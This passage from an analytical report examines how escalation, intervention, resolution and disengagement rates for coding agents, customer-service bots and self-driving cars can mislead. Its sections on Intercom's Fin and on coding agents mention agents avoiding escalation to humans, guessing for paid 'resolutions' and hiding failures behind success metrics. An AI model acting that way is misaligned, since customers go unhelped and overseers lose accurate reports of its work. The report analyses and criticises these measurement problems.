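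Grouping tasks by length helps because longer tasks are usually harder. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's data, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Those figures cover requests from customers' software. If people start to delegate longer tasks, the average across all tasks can rise or fall for that reason alone. The following example uses invented intervention rates.

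| | Short tasks needing intervention | Long tasks needing intervention | Share of tasks that are long | All tasks needing intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Same agent, shorter tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| Better agent, longer tasks | 15% | 45% | 90% | 42% |

The last column makes the unchanged agent look better and the agent that improved look slightly worse. The separate columns for short and long tasks are correct for both agents. OpenAI's researchers have been delegating increasingly complex work, so a single company-wide average could easily have hidden an improvement.

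Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Two six-hour tasks can differ a lot in how clear the instructions are or how easy the result is to test, and people may learn which long tasks are safe to hand over. The intervention figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often an agent failed because nobody stepped in. OpenAI leaves tasks out of the success rate if the classifier couldn't determine their outcome, so an agent that stopped asking for help could produce more work of uncertain quality without lowering the rate.

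## Customer service agents: when an unescalated conversation counts as solved

Salesforce, which sells business software, has published two reports on the customer-service agents that firms build with its Agentforce product. *New Agentic Enterprise Index Shows 119% Agent Growth* (Salesforce, 2025) reported that the rate of escalation to humans rose from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32% in the second, and attributed the rise to agents getting better at recognising when a customer needed a human. In its August follow-up, Salesforce (2026) described the rate as steady at 32%, presented this as a sign of deepening trust, and said that agents had solved seven in ten customer chats without human help.

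Salesforce treated both the rise and the plateau as good news. Either reading could be true, but the figures it published can't test them. The claim about the rise depends on precision and recall, which can't be calculated from an escalation rate. Imagine 1,000 chats per quarter, of which 250 need a human. In the first quarter the agent escalates 220, including 150 of the 250, so its recall is 60% and its precision 68%. In the second quarter it escalates 100 more, which raises the escalation rate from 22% to 32% whichever chats it adds. If 75 of the extra 100 needed a human, recall rises to 90% and precision to 70%, and Salesforce is right. If the agent picked them at random, only about 13 needed a human. Recall then rises to just 65%, precision falls to 51%, and the agent is no better at spotting chats that need a human.

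Some developers publish these measures. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in difficulty and routes them to the right place, with handoff precision and recall both above 90%.

The second claim depends on the word "solved". The seven in ten is apparently just 100% minus 32%. On the index's landing page, Salesforce calls these unescalated chats autonomous resolutions and treats their steady rate as proof that agents can handle more work without harming the customer experience. It also cites a survey in which customer-service organisations said satisfaction was the measure that had improved most after they deployed agents. That is some evidence of quality, but it comes from the organisations rather than their customers and isn't specific to unescalated chats.

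### What else changed at Salesforce's customers

The average agent could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end. A skill is something like looking up a record or answering a question. Extra skills should reduce escalations if customers keep asking for the same things, but firms may have started sending their agents harder requests.

In that case the agent could have improved even though its escalation rate stayed flat, like the coding agent in the previous section's example, which improved while its tasks got longer. The rate could also stay flat if the agent got worse and its work got easier. Salesforce would need to publish escalation rates by type of request, along with some measure of errors, to separate these cases.

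Chat volume grew too, although Salesforce describes the growth in two ways. According to its announcement, agents handled 170 times more chats than before. According to its landing page, the share of customer-service sessions handled by agents rose more than 170-fold. If the second version is right, agents must have started with less than 0.6% of sessions, since a larger share would have grown past 100%. The early 22% would then come from small trials, perhaps limited to questions that firms expected their agents to answer, and the later 32% from something closer to a full service.

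The second report covers February 2025 to April 2026, so it begins in the quarter for which the first gave a rate of 22%. If Salesforce counted the same way both times, the rate wasn't steady over the whole period. The early rate would barely affect an average over all chats, though, because if the number of chats grew 170-fold at a steady rate, February and March 2025 would account for less than half a percent of them.

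Salesforce included only firms that had agents running in every month of the period, so firms joining late can't shift the average within a report. But this also leaves out any firm that switched its agent off, including those that did so because customers hated it. A firm that stopped using its agent in autumn 2025 could appear in the first report but not the second.

### A customer who gives up

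Companies use several similar-sounding terms for these results. Containment is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human, or 100% minus the escalation rate. Deflection is the share of enquiries that never reach human staff, and it often includes people who found the answer in a help article. Resolution should mean that the customer's problem is solved, but companies can rarely observe that directly.

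Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counts two kinds of resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a confirmed resolution as one where the customer replies with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists two other outcomes. A conversation is escalated if Fin hands it to staff, and abandoned if the customer leaves before Fin answers.

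For example, a customer's parcel is missing, and Fin either wrongly tells her that it will arrive tomorrow or asks her a question before giving any answer. The table shows what she might do next.

| What the customer does | Containment | Fin's count | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a human in the chat | Escalated | No resolution, no charge | No |
| Gives up | Contained | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | No |
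| Returns to the same chat next day and gets a human | Escalated | Resolution deducted | Yes |
| Starts a new chat next day | First chat contained | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Yes |
| Telephones next day | Contained | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Only if the company links the call to the chat |
| Leaves when Fin asks a clarifying question | Contained | Abandoned, no charge | No |

The entries for the new chat and the phone call follow from Sher's rule that Intercom deducts a resolution when the customer returns to the same conversation. The agent didn't solve the problem in any of the six cases, yet four count as contained and three as resolved. The customer who telephones shows why containment and deflection differ, since her chat counts as contained but she still took up a human's time.

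Poor service may increase the number of assumed resolutions. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated complaint handling and found that customers tended to leave earlier when the agent was weaker. If the agent has already given some kind of answer, the early exit looks like a quick success. Longer conversations aren't a reliable sign of quality either, because some agents kept customers talking for many turns without getting closer to a solution. The customers were simulated, so the results are only suggestive about real ones.

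A conversation also counts as resolved when a member of staff steps in after Fin has answered, provided the customer hasn't asked for more help. Intercom told customers the opposite at an event in May 2025, then corrected this in a reply to bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its user forum. In an earlier post, bosbeest had described staff who saw that Fin's answer was wrong and sent the right one before the customer could ask for a person. Intercom counted these conversations as assumed resolutions. Sher mentions that a conversation can count as resolved even when the customer asks for a person, if Fin has been set to collect information first and the customer then stops replying.

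Confirmed resolutions are better evidence, but there may be few of them. Another user on the forum reported that their confirmed resolution rate had risen from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began learning from past conversations. Even at the higher rate, most customers did not confirm that their problem was solved. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution*, an entry in its learning centre, sets a stricter standard than the company's billing rule because it requires the agent to confirm the resolution with the customer.

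A customer's thanks doesn't prove that the answer was right, since someone who has just received good news about a refund might well type "that helped" even if the news is false. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, recalls an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, and the airline had to pay the customer $880.

The definition of an escalation varies as well. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a check for whether a customer-service agent has escalated. It counts transferring the customer or opening a ticket for a human specialist, but not giving the customer a phone number or an email address. A firm that replaced transfers with a phone number would therefore see its measured escalation rate fall, even if just as many customers spoke to staff.

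### Payment per resolution

Intercom's standard price for Fin is $0.99 for each resolved service conversation, whether the resolution is confirmed or assumed. Intercom earns nothing if Fin escalates because the customer asked for a human or seemed frustrated. On price alone, Intercom is therefore always better off if Fin attempts an answer.

For example, say Fin has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and half of the customers who get a wrong answer leave without asking for help. Intercom can expect payment for 30% + 35% = 65% of such conversations, an average of about $0.64 per conversation. If Fin escalates immediately, Intercom gets nothing. The incentive to guess is stronger here than in the accuracy benchmarks discussed earlier, because some wrong answers earn money.

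Those wrong answers mostly hurt the company that buys the service, but it may not notice. It pays $0.99 instead of a worker's wages, and its dashboard shows a resolution, so its own managers also have a reason to welcome a low escalation rate.

Intercom's rules limit the problem. It refunds the charge for a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation, Fin escalates by default when it detects frustration, and the buyer can add escalation rules. A vendor whose agent keeps annoying people will also lose business. Intercom's revenue would rise if it made Fin reluctant to escalate, but that doesn't show that it has done so.

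Intercom has since extended its pricing from resolutions to "outcomes", which it argues reflects the value of Fin's work more accurately. One of the new outcomes is a handoff to a human at the end of a procedure the buyer has set up. This reduces Intercom's incentive to avoid escalation, because it now earns the same for a planned handoff as for a resolution. But it makes the numbers harder to interpret, because a handoff costs $0.99 and counts towards Fin's outcome rate if the instruction is part of a procedure, but not if the same instruction is a general escalation rule.

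A company could have 1,000 conversations a month, of which Fin resolves 600 and passes 100 about damaged goods to staff under a general rule. If an engineer moves that rule into a procedure, the outcome rate rises from 60% to 70% and the bill from $594 to $693, even though the same 100 customers still reach a human. Fin's resolution rate doesn't change, and Intercom's reports separate escalations caused by configuration from those customers requested, so a careful operator can work out what happened.

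### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced results from a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

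Repeat inquiries are the most informative of these figures, because the others would look good even if many answers were wrong. But TechRadar suggested that the drop in repeat inquiries could partly reflect people avoiding the chatbot. The drop would also mean less if customers with unsolved problems switched to another channel that Klarna didn't count.

The assistant may also have made few errors because it attempted little. Ivanova cites Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024 and found no hallucinations. He said it recited the documentation and quickly passed him to human support, so it mostly served to filter requests before they reached staff.

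In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had led to "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to reach a human. The change was small, though news reports described it as a reversal. Ivanova reports that Klarna had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot and that a spokesperson called the company "still AI-first". Klarna had never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that it was outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents at the time. The company did not give up on automation either. In 2026, Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reported that Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000.

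March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski later said AI often handled basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled human. By then the assistant was doing the work of 800 people. If most chats are basic, average satisfaction can match that of human agents even while customers with complex problems get worse service. Klarna's 2024 claim and its 2025 regret could therefore both be accurate.

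Commonwealth Bank of Australia based a staffing decision on a similar measure. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot. The bot asked callers what they needed and sent them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

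The Finance Sector Union disputed the claim, saying in *WIN*, a post on its website, that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the cuts. It admitted in a statement to Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The statement didn't mention call volumes, but the union says management admitted failing to consider that an increase in calls would continue for months. At the annual meeting, the bank's chairman said "We made a mistake", according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, told the meeting that some of the jobs offered back were different from the ones people had lost.

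The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. In an invented example, staff take 20,000 calls a week until a bot starts handling 2,000 of them, which leaves staff with 18,000. If demand then rises by 15% to 23,000 and the bot still handles 2,000, staff take 21,000 calls, more than before the bot arrived. A bank planning its staffing therefore needs to forecast how many calls will reach humans, and can't rely on the number the bot removes. We can't infer much about the bot's accuracy from this case, because neither side published an error rate.

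### What customers do next

The best public test of using repeat contact to check outcomes comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on its Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that took some of their standardised chats, while another 345 workers handled every chat themselves. The researchers checked whether each customer contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days.

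A monitoring algorithm escalated a chat to a human if the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. A supervisor could also take over before the algorithm escalated the chat. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats that humans handled from start to finish.

| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating out of 5 |
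|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear difference | −0.86 |
| Request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Customer frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

In the unescalated chats, the agent did about as well as humans on repeat contact, but customers rated it much lower. The researchers suggest that the agent solved problems about as well as humans did, but that customers disliked how it communicated. That is plausible, though customers who gave up would also leave a low rating and not come back.

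The comparison may also make the agent look better than it is. The unescalated chats were probably easier than the human chats matched with them, because the difficult ones had already gone to a human. The researchers matched on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but they couldn't match on whether the agent could have handled the chat. An agent as good as the humans should perhaps have had *fewer* repeat contacts on this easier set.

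Frustrated customers had the worst outcomes, and the algorithm tended to escalate their chats late. Supervisors who stepped in earlier got better results. Workers also put less effort into the late escalations, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Some of the gap may arise because customers who become angry are harder to help. But if timing matters as much as the researchers believe, two agents with the same escalation rate can give very different service.

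### Choosing an outcome check

In the Alibaba data, 43% of chats led to another contact within seven days, and humans had handled nearly all of them. A repeat contact doesn't prove that the first answer was wrong, because the customer may just want an update, so an operator should compare the agent's rate with the rate for similar chats handled by staff. Still, a figure that high makes "unescalated" a poor substitute for "solved". If the same rate applied to the 680 of every 1,000 Salesforce chats that go unescalated, about 292 of those customers would be back within a week, and the share counted as solved would fall from about seven in ten to about four in ten.

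The result also depends on how a company defines a repeat contact. A seven-day window misses a customer who returns after ten days because a promised refund hasn't arrived. The company has to link chats, emails and phone calls from the same person and decide whether they concern the same issue. If it changes any of these rules, the rate can change even though the agent hasn't.

Reopened cases are easier to count because the customer returns to an existing conversation, but they exclude customers who start a new one or call instead. Complaints point to more serious failures, but they are rarer and arrive later, and their number can fall because the form has become harder to find.

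Satisfaction surveys leave out customers who don't respond. On Taobao, only 17% of chats received a rating, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. The average for all chats would be about 1.4 if everyone else had given the lowest score and about 4.8 if they had given the highest. It is surely somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the ratings. Comparisons between groups are safer when their response rates are similar, as they were in the experiment, although different kinds of customers may still have responded in each group.

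An overall satisfaction score can also stay flat when a small part of the service gets worse. Among workers who supervised the agent, ratings for standardised chats fell by 0.41 points. Ratings for their other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more time for those chats. Standardised chats made up only 5.8% of the total, so the average across all chats did not change significantly.

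If the agent refunds an order that doesn't qualify, the customer has no reason to report the error. They are likely to be pleased, give a high rating and not contact support again. The case would then pass every check based on customer behaviour. Comparing refunds with order records and company policy would catch the error. Wrong answers that involve no payment and prompt no complaint are hard to find without auditing a sample of conversations.

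## Self-driving cars: a decade of counting human takeovers in California

For more than a decade, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported how often a human took over. The state passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and its testing rules date from September 2014 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*). Each company had to file an annual report on its "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system shut off or the test driver took control. Journalists used these reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in 2026, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

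### What companies had to count

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* says that, with a test driver in the car, a disengagement occurs when a failure of the technology is detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to take over immediately. The company had to describe the cause of the disengagement in plain language, say who initiated it, and report the miles each car drove every month.

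A car that detects its own fault and hands control to the driver is doing something close to escalating, while a driver who grabs the wheel is interrupting the car. The full reports let readers separate the two, but the usual headline figure adds them together.

The words "safe operation requires" give the company a lot of discretion over which takeovers to report. Suppose a driver brakes because the car seems slow to react to a cyclist, and engineers later replay the scene and conclude that the car would have stopped in time. The company can argue that safety didn't require the takeover and leave it out. If it had 100 takeovers in a million miles and judged 80 unnecessary, it would report one disengagement per 50,000 miles instead of one per 10,000.

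The California DMV describes the rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the rule's text. Companies could easily have interpreted it differently too. The takeover rate also depends on what a company tells its drivers. Asking them to take over at the slightest doubt makes tests safer but raises the rate.

### Waymo's rate and the miles behind it

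Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018, according to techyes.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy of a Verge article. The other figures below come from thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a copy of another Verge article, and from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*.

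| Company and year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018 | 11,017 |
| Cruise, 2019 | 12,221 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 646 |

Between 2018 and 2025, Waymo went from a service that had barely started to one that carried paying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel, yet its miles per disengagement rose by only 75%. Its technology surely improved by more than that. The figure probably understates the improvement mainly because the easiest miles were no longer counted.

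Companies had to report disengagements under testing permits but not under deployment permits, which cover commercial service (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). A company applies for a deployment permit where it trusts its cars most, and once it has one, its disengagement reports no longer include the miles driven under that permit.

Suppose a company tests on a million easy miles with one disengagement per 50,000 miles, and on a million hard miles with one per 5,000. It reports 220 disengagements, or one per 9,091 miles. It then moves the easy miles into commercial service, so its next report covers only the hard ones and the figure drops to 5,000. If the software then improves enough to halve the disengagement rate, the figure rises to 10,000, which is only 10% higher than in the first report.

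The reports still included driverless tests, but those counts measure something different. No test driver was there to take over early, so the rule counted only deactivations needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

The missing miles now far outnumber the reported ones. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026 alone, although that figure includes other states.

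Where a company tests also affects its rate. In 2017 Waymo moved most of its fleet to Arizona, and California's reports exclude driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. A company could therefore improve its California rate by doing its hardest tests elsewhere. Waymo attributed most of its 2016 disengagements to software glitches but dozens to causes that included "recklessly behaving" road users, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Google waymo self driving car disengagement dmv california*, also copied from The Verge. A car that moves from a quiet suburb to a busy city centre will meet more reckless road users, however good its software is.

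Nuro, which supplies the technology for a planned Uber robotaxi, had more than three times as many disengagements per mile in 2025 as in 2024. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Uber's attempt to limit its legal liability, took this as evidence that Nuro's cars weren't ready. That may be true, but Nuro also drove a quarter fewer miles, and harder roads or more cautious drivers could also have raised the rate.

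### Defending a flawed number

Waymo once said that its lower takeover rate in 2018 indicated that its cars were getting better at rare situations. But by February 2020, developers were complaining that the takeover reports were neither a relevant nor an accurate way to measure technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), which summarised a Reuters article.

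The developers had a good case, though they also had an interest in avoiding unflattering comparisons. Consumer Watchdog had already made the best argument for the other side in a statement published by Automotive Testing Technology International, which said that disengagement and crash reports "give the public a window" into the technology. Companies had to report their test mileage along with their disengagements, and without mileage nobody can calculate a rate of crashes or faults. There was little other data at the time, since federal crash reporting for these cars began only in 2021.

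A drop from 2,044 miles to 646 is a good reason to ask Nuro what happened, but it isn't enough to rank Nuro against Waymo. The California DMV said the reports weren't designed for comparing companies.

### When the car asks for advice

Remote assistance is much closer to escalation. When a driverless car encounters a situation it can't handle alone, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a person in an office who gives it information or advice. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, distinguishes this remote assistant from a remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance.

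Waymo told Congress that its driving system contacts remote staff when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and that it can reject their advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The staff don't watch the cars for trouble, so the system determines when to request help.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars needed help from remote operators, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of these sessions changed the car's driving plan. The first figure would be an escalation rate. The second would be a rough measure of precision, though a session that only confirms the car's plan may still be worthwhile. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars needed help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office.

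Their reasons varied. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the frequency "varies" and that Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, was confident in its procedures. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that its technology was changing fast and that figures without a common standard "could be misleading". Waymo claimed that improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help but gave no number, according to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say*.

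May Mobility has a point about comparisons between companies. Its vehicles can ask an assistant to approve a driving choice that goes beyond their pre-approved behaviour, so the number of requests depends partly on what the vehicles are allowed to do. If May Mobility let them cross a solid line around a parked lorry without asking, requests would fall while the vehicles' ability stayed the same. This is a reason to publish the definition along with the figure, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish its own rate over time.

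Readers can't assess Waymo's claim of a reduction without the figure, because wider permissions or more trips on familiar streets could also have caused the reduction.

Staffing puts a rough upper limit on how many requests for help Waymo's remote assistants can answer per trip. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, according to thevergenews.pages.dev, a copy of a Verge article from February 2026, which makes 11,760 hours of work a week. By September, Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If staffing hadn't changed by then, assistants could give at most 1.4 minutes of help per trip. That is enough for almost three requests per trip if each takes 30 seconds, or fewer than one if each takes two minutes. The true rate should be lower because assistants are sometimes idle,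 but the published figures can't narrow it much further.

The person who answers can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In a log of escalations, the car's request would look like a success, because the car asked for help when it needed it. The formula at the start of this report lowers the threshold for acting alone when the recipient is less reliable, but that makes sense only if the company knows how reliable its recipients are.

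The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts that Waymo's remote assistants are reliable enough. Half of them work overseas and need only a local driving licence. The average one-way delay between car and assistant is 250 milliseconds for overseas staff and 150 for those in the United States. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show that overseas staff give worse advice, and the office's report doesn't establish whether the assistant in the school bus case lacked an American licence. All the companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the school bus case is evidence that this safeguard can fail.

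### Crashes as an outcome check

Waymo now uses crash rates as evidence that its cars are safe. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The confidence intervals below were calculated for this report from Waymo's counts. They account for random variation in those counts but treat the human rate as exact.

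| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

This evidence is much stronger than a disengagement rate. Injury crashes are counted whether or not the car requested a takeover, so the count includes cases where the car made a mistake with high confidence. A company can lower its disengagement rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, but if the cars aren't good enough, that will cause more crashes. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers, who have no disengagement rate.

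A crash rate can still be wrong. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months under a federal rule that counts any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's federally reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. People seldom report such bumps. Even injury crashes often go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that police records miss 32% of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate and may not be right for the cities where Waymo operates.

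The human rate also depends heavily on the place.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's crash rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because dense areas have more crashes, but it makes the results depend on how good the weighting is. With the Los Angeles benchmark, the reduction in San Francisco would be 73%.

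The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a reduction of 68%. Because Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76% through chance alone.

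The larger uncertainty is which crashes an ordinary driver would report. If the researchers had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been only 37%. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which crashes it covers.

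IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither had published its driverless mileage. Cruise, which has since given up its robotaxi business, had a slightly better disengagement rate in 2019 than Waymo had in 2018, but without a comparable crash rate we can't tell whether its cars also crashed less often.

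### Which humans to compare with

Average human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, and many drive old cars without automatic emergency braking. Critics cited by Infobae argue that Waymo's results mainly show how well such braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles they drive. Both points are fair. Comparing robotaxis with the traffic they replace makes sense for a city that wants fewer injuries, but testing whether the software drives as well as a good driver requires a harder benchmark.

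Insurance claims are one measure of safety. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared third-party claims against Waymo's cars with those against people driving the newest vehicles, which removes much of the advantage of modern safety equipment. Claims include minor collisions that never reach the police, because people want compensation for damage to their cars. But they miss crashes where nobody seeks payment or only the insured driver is harmed.

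Crash and claim counts leave out errors that cause no damage. The car that passed the school bus would not appear in either count if it hit nobody. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that aggregated safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

Crash rates also measure the whole service, including the remote assistants, so a crash avoided because a human gave the car good advice still improves Waymo's rate. This matters if Waymo cuts its remote staff because crash rates are low, though it makes no difference to a pedestrian. The best evidence that the cars need less help would be a falling rate of requests per mile together with a steady or falling crash rate on the same kinds of road, but Waymo publishes only the crash rate.

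### How many miles rare crashes demand

More serious crashes are rarer, so their rate takes more miles to measure. If human drivers have r crashes per million miles, the chance that they would drive m million miles without one is e^(−rm). This falls below 5% when rm reaches 3, so a self-driving car has to drive 3/r million miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes less often than human drivers.

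A car that is better than human drivers but not perfect must drive much farther to show it. If it has 20% fewer crashes, it averages 0.8N crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have N. Chance moves that number up or down by about 1.96 × √(0.8N), and the gap of 0.2N exceeds this variation once N reaches about 77. The first two human rates in the table are Waymo's benchmarks, and the rate for fatal crashes is an assumption.

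| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Miles needed with no crashes | Miles needed with 20% fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 20 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 370 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million | 7.7 billion |

These figures agree with an estimate from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Consumer Watchdog quotes RAND as saying that proving safety in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions. Waymo needed fewer miles to show a reduction in serious injuries because the reduction was so large. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) drew the first statistical conclusions about serious injuries from 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

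The problem returns in the figures for individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which appears on its website as a 100% reduction. Average human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Waymo may be just as safe in Atlanta as elsewhere, but this figure is weak evidence for it.

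The software also changes as the miles accumulate, so a total of 271 million miles combines many versions, and the latest may have driven only a small share of them. If an update made the cars slightly worse at something rare, the overall rate would hardly change for months.

A new company can't measure its crash rate early enough to help it decide whether to remove the safety driver. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy ordinary-sized vehicles. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety. At Nuro's 2025 rate, the same distance would produce about 77 disengagements, each with a description of what went wrong. Engineers and regulators therefore still need an early warning that occurs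 more often than crashes, even if it is harder to interpret.

### What California counts now

The new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), replaced disengagement reports in April. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles, collisions and miles driven.

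The closest replacement for a disengagement is a system failure, where a malfunction stops the automated system from driving reliably and the test driver takes over. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, which makes the measure narrower and more relevant to safety. But the company still has to judge whether a malfunction or the driver's caution led to a takeover.

Hard braking takes less judgement to count. Under the rule as the California DMV proposed it in February, a test vehicle's braking counts if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Sensors can record this without anyone deciding whether the braking was necessary. A company could still reduce the count by making its cars brake later or more gently, which isn't always safer.

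Some of the new measures also apply to commercial service. Companies must report their deployed mileage, so outsiders can calculate rates for firms that used to keep that figure private. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech. An illegal pass of a school bus can now be recorded even if nobody is hurt.

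An immobilisation counts when a driverless vehicle needs a person to drive it away, either from the driver's seat or remotely. A car that stops, requests advice and carries on doesn't count. Companies must describe their remote assistance in their safety case, the structured argument that their vehicles are safe enough. The California DMV asks what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond, what data they see, how long the signal takes and how the company trains them, but its list doesn't include how often the cars request help.

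## Sampling the cases that were never referred: document review and money-laundering alerts

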